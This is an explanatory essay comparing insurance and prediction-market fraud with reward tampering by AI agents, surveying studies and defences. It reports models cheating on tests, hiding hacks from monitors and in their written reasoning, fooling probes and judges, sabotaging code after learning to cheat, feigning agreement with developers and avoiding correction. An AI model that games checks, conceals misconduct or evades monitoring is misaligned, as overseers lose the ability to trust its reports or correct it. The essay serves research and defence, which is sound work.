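Other contracts depend on a measurement that traders can influence. Carter (2026) reported in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that in August 2026 Polymarket began using an average price over a period of time to settle markets on seven cryptocurrencies, in order to limit manipulation. Suppose a coin trades at $99.90 and a contract pays if the price is above $100 at noon. If only the price at noon counts, a trader can win by pushing it to $101 for one second.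 If the contract uses the average price over a minute, the same push raises that average by less than two cents. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive without requiring anyone to catch the manipulator.

American law requires licensed exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. That standard is hard to meet for a contract that pays out based on which words one executive says. Exchanges also investigate traders, as KSMU reported a week before the American midterm elections in *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). But the number of investigations is a poor measure of the chance of being caught, which also depends on how many people cheated.

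Many suspicious cases involve people who may have known a result early without changing it. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets* that the football award's organiser complained after 12 Polymarket accounts made about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five. Landymore (2026) describes a more dangerous kind of leak in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. An insider with some control over the decision could also change the result to suit his bet, and his winning trades might look exactly like those of someone who only knew the result early.

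Successful bets are weak evidence by themselves. In November 2026 The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate elections. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider record and found that it suggested other explanations. The sinking of his ships was likewise weak evidence by itself against the retired shipmaster in Cardiff. Polymarket's trades are public, so outsiders can at least check a trader's other bets, which the courts of inquiry could not easily do.

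An exchange can avoid much of this by choosing events that traders cannot cause. Kalshi agreed in August 2026 to use The Weather Company's data to settle some of its weather markets, which were on course for $1.1 billion of trading a year. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, noted that people have very little control over the weather and that insider trading on it is much harder. The exchange still has to protect the measurement, because a trader might be able to warm a thermometer.

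## What happens when models are told or trained not to tamper?

A developer can forbid tampering in the prompt, the text that sets the agent its task, or train against it by taking away reward whenever a monitor catches the agent tampering. Because an instruction doesn't change the agent, its effect depends on how readily the agent already obeys. Training does change the agent, but only through the tampering that the monitor notices. The Edinburgh bookseller faced something like both at once, since his policy forbade him to burn the shop and threatened him with a loss. But his insurer could not put him through the same night thousands of times and adjust his habits after each one, as a developer can when training an agent.

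### Telling an agent not to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the scoring of its research tasks instead of doing the work. In one task, the model had to make a language-model training program run faster without changing the result. The scoring software timed the program and compared the trained model with a reference copy, so o3 could get an excellent score by skipping the training and handing in the reference copy. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found that models cheated on this task almost every time, and that several changes to the instructions did not really help.

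The same post describes an independent repeat of the experiment. o3 cheated in all ten attempts at the task, as judged by another language model. Telling it that it could not just copy the reference model changed nothing, and neither did a long, careful rewrite of the instructions. When the experimenter added "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", o3 cheated in three attempts out of ten. If the warning had no effect, a gap that wide would appear about three times in a thousand, but the experimenter had tried other wordings first, which weakens this evidence.

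Oddly, a vague threat of disqualification worked where a precise ban had failed, even though nobody had set up a way to disqualify the model. The experimenter had noticed that o3 sometimes treated the task as a game with a scoreboard, and so chose a warning that suited a game. The bookseller is also restrained by his own estimate of the danger, whatever the true chance of proof. But a threat that works because the model thinks it is in a contest may do nothing in ordinary use. o3 cheated as before when the task read like a casual request from a colleague and did not include the warning.

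Cheating is easier to establish on a task that nobody can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description of the program. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed had cheated.

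Even with instructions refined to discourage cheating, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of repairs to real software with many files when one expected answer had been changed. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles changed in the same way.

Zhong and colleagues also compared four versions of the instructions on puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. All four forbade the models to modify the tests. Under the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape the program to fit it. With this version, GPT-5's rate fell from as much as 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's fell to 33 per cent. The wording made no significant difference to how well the models did on the original puzzles, whose tests did not contradict each other.

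The strict wording reduced cheating much less on the software repairs. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time under a looser wording and 54 per cent under the strict one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55 per cent to 50. Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating much more by letting the model report an error in the task to a human and stop. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 per cent to 9 and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Similarly, an owner who wants to leave the trade is easier to deter from insurance fraud if he can find a buyer.

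The models also differed in how they cheated. Claude models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, a form of tampering that every version of the instructions explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used several methods, including writing programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This obeys the words "do not modify the tests" but defeats their purpose, so a ban that names one method can lead an agent to use another.

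### Do newer models obey?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from the main developers in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users would not want. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link to rate it, but can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. Every model cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 cheated most, and the Claude models cheated least.

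Telling the models not to use the specific trick available almost eliminated cheating in the sales task but reduced it much less in the coding tasks. The researchers expect such instructions to help less in practice, because developers seldom know in advance which trick to name. Offering the models a way out again helped with some tasks. In one setting, a model had to complete several pieces of work, one of which was missing its description. After the researchers told the models to skip anything they could not do, Grok 4 invented an answer 7 per cent of the time, and every other model did so less than 3 per cent of the time.

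Anthropic has tested the effect of an instruction on two of its 2026 models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates on impossible tasks:

| Model and task | No ban | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen and mouse | 24.0% | 31.6% |
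| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen and mouse | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Without a ban, Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less than Opus 4.6, and the ban reduced its cheating more. It still ignored the ban on one coding task in five. When Opus 4.6 worked through the screen, it cheated more often with the ban than without it.

By December 2026 some models rarely cheated. The AI safety company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates were all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A gap that large between models facing the same scenarios must come mainly from how their developers built and trained them, though a single rate for each model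 cannot show what effect an instruction not to cheat has.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more direct evidence that training matters. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with rewards for solving reasoning problems. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. Across the pairs, cheating rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Developers had rewarded these models on coding problems, among other things, so training may have strengthened the habits that an instruction not to cheat on code has to overcome. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that change their own behaviour as they work, and calls the protection from safety reminders and other prompt constraints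 "superficial".

### How a penalty can favour concealment

A developer can target the habits directly by penalising tampering during training. Suppose honest work succeeds half the time, earning an agent 0.5 points on average. Tampering earns 1 point if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor detects it. The agent can tamper openly or in a way the monitor usually misses.

| What the agent does | Chance the monitor sees it | Average reward |
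|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | – | 0.5 |
| Tampers openly | 80% | −0.6 |
| Tampers and conceals it | 10% | 0.8 |

Training therefore suppresses open tampering and strengthens concealed tampering at the expense of honest work. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the agent sometimes conceals its tampering by chance, just as the robot first spilled dirt by accident.

Suppose that at first 90 per cent of the agent's attempts are honest, 9 per cent are open tampering and 1 per cent are concealed tampering. Suppose also that each round of training raises the odds of concealed tampering relative to honest work by 35 per cent. After 15 rounds, concealed tampering and honest work are about equally common, and open tampering has almost disappeared. The agent now tampers in half of its attempts, up from a tenth. But the monitor flags only 5 per cent of all attempts, down from 7.3 per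 cent, so anyone who looked only at its reports would conclude that the penalty was working.

A heavier penalty can reverse this. If the agent loses 5 points each time the monitor catches it, concealed tampering averages 0.4 points, less than honest work. But monitors also flag some honest work by mistake. If this one flags 5 per cent of honest attempts and they receive the same penalty, the penalty has to exceed 8.5 points before honest work scores higher on average. If it flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, the same rate at which it catches concealed tampering, no penalty can make honest work score higher.

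A better monitor would also help, since any tampering it catches more than a quarter of the time earns less than honest work. An easier task would help too. If honest work succeeded nine times in ten, it would earn 0.9, and even concealed tampering would not be worth it. The example is much simpler than a real training run, but researchers have begun to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal account of why training makes some traits more common and checks it on several models.

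### What happened when developers penalised tampering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI researchers used one language model to read the reasoning of another as it worked on software (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the agent's actions and results, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

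The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. With light training, the agent became more capable and better behaved. With more training, it learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking while its written reasoning looked innocent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect. Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

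Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and would have mentioned 80 of the later 126. The hacks it mentioned would therefore have fallen by about a tenth, while those it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

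Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the other run, although it comes from comparing only two runs. Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully solve the problem, since other research suggests that penalizing only a model's output can also make its reasoning less candid.

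### When penalties worked

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why some penalties fail and others succeed. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. The model learned to do this without any encouragement. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the problems in a different order each time.

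One monitor was a larger language model that read each answer and judged whether it was a hack. The other was a probe, a small program that looks for signs of hacking in the numbers inside the model being trained while it writes. Both seemed accurate before training, but the model still learned to hack in most runs when either monitor was used to impose a simple penalty. It presented its tampering in ways that misled the language-model monitor. Against the probe, it first exploited mistakes the probe already made, and later its internal workings shifted so that the probe no longer detected the hacking.

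Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that had the correct answers but randomly gave wrong ones some of the time. Those that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. An agent can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but if a monitor always overlooks the same thing, the agent is rewarded for finding it. Fire insurers who judged applicants by reputation had this weakness too, because respectable-looking applicants could be the ones who posed the risk.

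More capable judges were harder to fool, although they had scored about the same as weaker ones before training. But tricks the model had learned against one judge also worked on others. That judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training, and three judges the model had never faced did 30 to 34 per cent worse on the same answers. So a developer who keeps a second monitor in reserve cannot assume it will catch what the first one misses.

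A stronger penalty suppressed more hacking but also taught the model more evasion, at least against the probe. Under the harshest penalty, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, in a form that satisfied the probe. Wong and colleagues also tried discarding the attempts the probe flagged, so the model learned nothing from them. This stopped the model's internal workings from shifting, but the model could still learn to hack in ways the probe had never detected.

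Hacking was less common when the problems were easier, as expected from the calculation that includes honest work. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard problems and in 60 per cent of runs on the easy ones.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In the first, the reward for medical answers also favoured agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. With easier questions, a more sensitive monitor and a more capable judge, the model agreed with such guesses no more often than one trained without the loophole, and its answers were just as good. The second task rewarded short biographies for detail, which encouraged the model to make facts up. An improved judge stopped this completely, but an improved probe barely reduced it.

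So a penalty can work, even against an agent that has thousands of chances to get around it. However, Wong and colleagues knew the loophole in advance and could measure how often the model used it. They studied one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and a larger one might evade a monitor in subtler ways. They concluded that no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring cannot replace a well-designed task.

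### Small cheats and larger ones

A penalty that leads a model to hide its hacking may do harm beyond the task, because learning to cheat in one setting can affect how a model behaves in others. In an early experiment on this, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad conduct, from flattering the user's political views to falsifying a checklist of finished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. They had never rewarded it for changing that code.

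The model that had gone through the series rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of those it also tried to cover this up. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the first model not to flatter users, it tampered much less often but did not stop. Ordinary training to be harmless made no significant difference. The setting was artificial, and the researchers had told the model that it was in training.

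In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a more realistic experiment. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including on the code for the experiment itself. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

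Other researchers have found weaker or narrower effects. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result in 2026 with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some misbehaved in other ways, and not in every run. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training on cheats that did little harm raised a model's rate of seriously harmful cheating from 28 to 78 per cent. But the low-harm and seriously harmful tasks had a similar structure, so this is better evidence that one kind of cheating leads to another than that cheating leads to sabotage.

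### Permitting the hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but no longer went on to sabotage and deception.

A plausible explanation is that training strengthens whatever the rewarded behaviour has in common with other behaviour. If the developer has forbidden tampering and the agent earns reward by doing it, the agent is being rewarded for breaking her rules and may become more willing to break others. If she has permitted tampering, the agent is following her instructions when it tampers, so the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience.

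This suggests that a ban nobody can check is worse in training than it was in insurance. If the bookseller burned his shop and got away with it, the ban failed, but it didn't make the fire more harmful. In training, a broken ban may do more harm than no ban. Cardiff's speculators may have learned a similar contempt for Parliament's other rules from honour policies, which were void in law but always paid, though nobody investigated this.

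Permission to tamper doesn't prevent the tampering, so the developer still gets an agent that has practised passing tests instead of writing working software. When she puts the agent to work, she must withdraw the permission by instructing it not to tamper, and even recent models sometimes ignore such instructions. The benefit of permission is also hard to predict, because how far tampering would otherwise spread to other misconduct varies from model to model.

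Whether the developer forbids tampering should therefore depend on how well she can enforce a ban during training. If her monitor catches nearly all tampering and is hard to fool, she can forbid it and penalise it, as Wong and colleagues did with the medical answers. If the monitor misses a lot, she would do better to permit tampering in training than to reward an agent for defying her. An insurer could not have permitted arson, because it would have had to pay for the burned shops, whereas a rigged test in a training run wastes some of the developer's training.

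### How AI tampering differs from arson

Fire insurers seldom had good evidence, but a developer can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used such records to examine agents that repeatedly rewrite the software around them, including the code that tests them and stores their scores. To test how well language models could audit these changes, the researchers planted improper edits among real ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, found 75 per cent of the improper edits and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of similar but harmless ones.

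A monitor that caught 75 per cent of planted edits was then used to audit the public records of five systems. It flagged tampering in 18 per cent of rewriting rounds in the best system and 85 per cent in the worst. Some of these flags will be false alarms, and nobody had verified which real edits were improper. Still, the monitor's detection rate on planted edits is far above the one arson in twenty that led to a conviction in M'Lagan's American city. Detection rates can be lower in complicated work. Monitors in the ImpossibleBench experiments caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on repairs to real software. None of those agents had trained against the monitor, and one that had would probably be harder to catch.

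A developer can also repeat a run, whereas a coroner could not repeat the night of the fire. Suppose an agent tampers every time and a monitor catches it one time in ten. Over 50 runs, the monitor has a 99.5 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Every copy of the agent is the same program, so what the developer learns from one copy applies to the rest, while an insurer learned very little about its other customers from one arsonist's conviction.

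Repetition also lets a developer compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra probably behaved better, but flags would also fall if training had made misbehaviour harder to notice, so the developer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the same monitor.

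An impossible test can serve as bait, because a pass proves that the agent cheated, however innocent its reasoning looks. To test its customers this way, an insurer would have had to let them profit from a fire and see who started one. However, an agent may recognise the bait. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues very rarely saw a model write that it might be in a test, but a model can notice without writing it down, and most developers reveal only part of their models' reasoning.

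Bait also becomes less effective if the developer trains on it. The agent may learn to behave only on tasks that look like bait, much as Baum feared would happen with safety training. The developer can avoid this by keeping some of the bait out of training. When an agent takes that bait, she can use what she learns to redesign the reward instead of punishing the agent for that case.

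## Which of the insurers' remedies work for AI agents?

A developer can redesign a reward to reduce what an agent gains by tampering or to take away its means of tampering, and neither requires catching the agent. Insurers and lawmakers tried both approaches with owners they could not convict, and most of their measures have a counterpart in AI.

### Capping the gain

Fire insurers tried to pay an owner no more than he had lost, and a developer can similarly limit the total reward an agent can collect. But a cap would have deterred the Edinburgh bookseller only because he had £600 of novels to lose. An agent with nothing to lose gains from any reward above zero, so a cap can at most make tampering worth less to it than doing the task.

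Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether that is enough. Agents in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and earned nearly 1 point for doing so quickly. They also received a bounded reward modelled on drives such as hunger. Each agent had three needs, which grew over time and which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. At each step it earned

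reward = *D* before the step − *D* after the step

where *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need started at 0.5, so *D* started at 0.75. When the rewards for a whole episode are added up, the intermediate values cancel and leave the starting value of *D* minus the final one. The total can therefore never exceed 0.75.

Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero. Using it was reward tampering because it changed the information the software used to compute the reward. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75. The agent then lost points as its needs grew back, and another reset only restored those points. An agent that reset once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 in each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, so agents had no reason to neglect the task.

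Without the reset action, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but only 2 of 80 learned it when the action was available. All 80 used the action more than five times per episode, but this is weak evidence that they had learned to tamper, because an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it about 91 times in a full-length episode. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, yet they still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the capped reward. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards for resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

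The cap had removed the reason to abandon the task, but these agents learned by trial and error, whereas the bookseller calculates the best plan in advance. Agents rewarded only for the task learned it in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents that also had the reset action and a capped reward they could give themselves.

A better choice of bounded reward did not solve the problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to test 240 such rewards and keep those that best helped agents learn. With one of the selected rewards, all 20 agents learned the key-and-door task, but only 4 of 20 did once a free reset action was available. The search never included that action, so it could not have favoured rewards that withstood it. Both studies used a single learning method on simple grids, and a better learner might find the plan that earns the most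 reward under the cap.

### Giving the agent a stake

Underwriters at Valparaiso made shipowners bear a quarter of their own risk. A developer can similarly make an agent bear a loss by subtracting points from its reward for damage. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering a box and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The direct route knocks over a vase, and a detour around it adds ten steps. The detour loses the robot 0.1 points, so any penalty above 0.1 for breaking the vase makes the detour worthwhile.

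The developer may not have thought of the vase. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues discussed a more general remedy, penalising an agent for its overall impact on its surroundings. But this also discourages useful changes, such as moving a chair to clean under it, so the developer still has to decide which changes matter.

A penalty worked well in the key-and-door grid. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 points for each use of the reset action, all 20 agents learned to reach the goal, compared with only three when the penalty was 0.01 points. In a simplified version of the grid, the best plan stops using the reset action once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Nobody had to investigate, because the software recorded every use and the agent could not alter the penalty.

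A stake that is part of the reward function is as vulnerable to tampering as the rest of the function. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent could cancel the penalty for rocks by switching a setting, much as a shipowner could buy insurance elsewhere for the part of the risk he was supposed to bear.

The agent can also evade the software that decides when to apply the penalty, without changing the penalty itself. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) put agents in a simulated three-dimensional world to gather apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's reward, and the agent could push the blocks. Ordinary agents tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes.

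The researchers then trained a detector, which caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. They penalised a new agent according to the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate exceeded one half. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. It learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and got past the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

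### Separating an action from its own rating

In 1909 Parliament barred ships' officers and crews from holding honour policies because they could cause a wreck. A developer can't give the reward to someone other than the agent, but she can stop an action from affecting its own rating. Uesato and colleagues did this with a method they called decoupled approval.

At every step, the agent independently selects two actions according to its current habits. It carries out one and submits the other to a supervisor. The supervisor rates that action by how good its consequences are likely to be in the long run, and training uses the rating to make the action more or less likely in future.

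Suppose that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but that tampering adds 10 points to the rating that comes back. If the agent does each half the time, the average ratings are:

| Arrangement | Rating for work | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks about the action it carries out | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled; tampering raises every rating | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled; tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 |

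In the middle row, tampering raises both averages by the same amount. Work still leads by one point, as it would if tampering were impossible, so training favours work even though the supervisor never notices the tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in the apple world with two learning methods. The agents tampered in 6 and 12 per cent of episodes. An agent that received its true reward by a secure route also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident. On the real task, the decoupled agents scored 13.7 and 11.9, the agent with the secure reward scored 14.8, and the ordinary agent scored 1.0.

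Decoupling accounts for only part of this improvement. Agents that were rated on the action they carried out, but maximised only the rating for the current step, tampered in 18 and 26 per cent of episodes. They tampered if they came across the blocks while gathering apples, but did not go looking for them.

The method fails in the situation in the last row of the table. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that tampering is a good idea, which would raise only the rating for tampering. The method also needs a supervisor that can judge an action's long-term effects in advance. In these experiments the supervisor was software derived from an agent trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were far better informed than a person's would usually be.

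Separation can also fail when the agent influences whoever decides the outcome. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality. A copy of the model that was no longer learning read only the rewritten text and decided whether to grant the loan. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The researchers rewarded the rewriting model according to the copy's decisions. The rewriting model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to the hints.

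### Judging plans by the present reward function

An act of 1774 let insurers rebuild a burnt house instead of paying cash, so an owner who wanted the money gained nothing from a fire. A developer can similarly arrange for an agent to gain nothing by changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

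Let *R*(*s*; *θ*) be the reward for a state *s* when the reward function has settings *θ*. At time *k*, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₜ) over future times *t*, so it can gain by changing the later settings. The redesigned agent applies its present settings to every future state and maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₖ).

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the redesigned agent gains nothing by switching the rock setting and bringing in everything, because it judges that plan by its present settings, which give rocks a negative value. It does better by bringing in only the diamond and leaving the settings alone.

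This can make an agent resist correction. Suppose the settings wrongly reward collecting rocks at first, but the user will correct them if the agent walks past the user. An agent that foresees this will avoid the user, because after the correction it would stop collecting the rocks that it now values. Everitt and colleagues describe another kind of agent, which plans as if it would always follow its present settings. This agent doesn't avoid the user or change the settings. But it also does nothing to protect the settings from accidents, and it may put itself in a position where it can't carry out a new instruction.

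These conclusions assume, among other things, that the settings affect nothing except the reward. If other agents could read the settings, an agent might change its own to convince the others that it would cooperate.

The developer could also have the agent treat the user's instructions as evidence of what she wants. The agent would then gain nothing by falsifying an instruction, because that would not change her wishes. It would still benefit from learning more about them, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate her forcefully. The developer must also specify how instructions relate to wishes, and a mistake there could lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction.

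*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns judgement by present values into a practical training method. When the agent receives a reward it did not expect, the software makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains only one of them on the new experience. It then scores both copies by the agent's present estimate of what behaviour is worth, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

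In one grid, the agent had to move a box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gave 5 points, and the agent could trigger it repeatedly only by moving the box down. The copy of the agent that learned from the faulty cell scored worse by the agent's earlier standards, so the software discarded the experience. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward did worse, because some of those experiences were useful.

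Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. They first needed some experience free of hacking to learn what honest work was worth. In the box grid, 300 steps of this experience were enough, but an agent given none hacked like an ordinary one. In five of the seven tasks, continuing to use the reward estimate learned from that early experience, without any temporary copies, worked just as well. The extra checking mattered where that estimate contained errors, and it made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

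The method also has a mathematical guarantee. If the agent's estimate of a copy's true performance is never wrong by more than some amount, accepting an experience can reduce true performance by at most twice that amount. The guarantee is weaker when the estimate is less accurate. Opryshko and colleagues point to an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If collecting boosts already raises the agent's estimate, the method won't reject plans to collect them.

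Judging plans by the present reward function also does not stop an agent from falsifying the function's input. In the grid where the agent watered tomatoes, a bucket could make every cell look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers gave it an accurate model of what would really happen to the tomatoes.

### Keeping the grading out of reach

From the 1870s, British inspectors could stop an unsafe ship from sailing, whatever its owner stood to gain. The equivalent for a coding agent is to keep the tests, answers and grading software where the agent cannot access them.

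*sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, describes thorough safeguards against tampering with the grade. The software copies the marking scheme into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished. It stops any programs the agent left running, checks that the grader hasn't been replaced, and takes the grade directly from the grader instead of from a file the agent could have changed. The grader ignores any instruction files the agent left behind.

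Many tests of AI agents have weak protections against cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that benchmarks usually keep the grading script in the same workspace as the agent's files, and that public ones rarely use stronger protections even though these are technically simple. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) reports an audit of five public benchmarks in which agents could cheat on more than 15 per cent of the tasks. Some tricks only faked the program's output, while others replaced parts of the operating system. The guide still favours giving agents full control of the machine while they work, because restrictions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways. This is reasonable if the grading then happens elsewhere.

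The developer also has to hide some tests, because an agent that can't tamper with the grader can still write a program that recognises the test inputs. *EvilGenie* (2025) lets agents read and edit the tests in their workspace, but secretly holds back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. If a problem has 20 tests, a program that just stores the answers to the 14 visible ones will probably fail the six hidden ones.

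Hidden tests do not help if the agent finds a correct solution that somebody else wrote. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a coding model, describes this as a recurring problem and gives an example. A model that had to fix a fault in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, downloaded the latest version, which already contained the repair. The repair works, and an ordinary user might be happy with it, but the developer was using the task to teach the model to find faults and instead rewarded it for looking up the answer.

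Developers respond by removing such opportunities. The training process in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) deletes records of later changes to a project, removes files that might reveal the solution and restricts access to the internet. If an agent tries something forbidden, the software blocks it, explains why and lets the agent continue. The developers also review the agents' actions, exclude confirmed cheating from training and use each case to improve the blocking rules. Developers can enforce this ban, but only against routes they have thought of or have already seen an agent use.

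Protection is hardest when the agent's job includes changing the software that tests it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a large, mostly harmless set of changes in which two lines replace the recorded accuracy with 100 per cent. The developer of such an agent needs a separate grader that the agent cannot edit, and must use that grader's results to decide which version of the agent to keep.

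### Paying only for results that carry proof

The 1909 act made a person prosecuted over a P.P.I. policy prove that he had a genuine interest in the ship. A developer can likewise require the agent to prove that its work is correct. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The developer can reward the agent when the checker accepts its proof, even if she could not have written or understood the proof.

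A proof that a program works for every possible input is much stronger than a set of tests, because an agent can pass five tests by memorising five answers. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) applies this idea to programs written in Rust. Software translates each program into Lean, and an AI system proves statements about the translation. The proofs cover only the translation, so the researchers also run both versions to see whether they behave alike.

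An agent that can edit the proof file can cheat by leaving a gap marked "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), adding an axiom (a statement assumed without proof) or replacing the theorem with an easier one. The researchers blocked all three by rejecting proofs with gaps, allowing only approved axioms and fixing the theorem in advance.

The checker also needs protection. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) took its reward from a server that reported whether each proof compiled and whether it had gaps. It argued that proofs also need an audit by Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks the logic. In *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), early versions of a system that translated mathematical papers into Lean sometimes reported that proofs were complete when they still had gaps. The researchers moved all checking to an environment that the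 agents could not enter.

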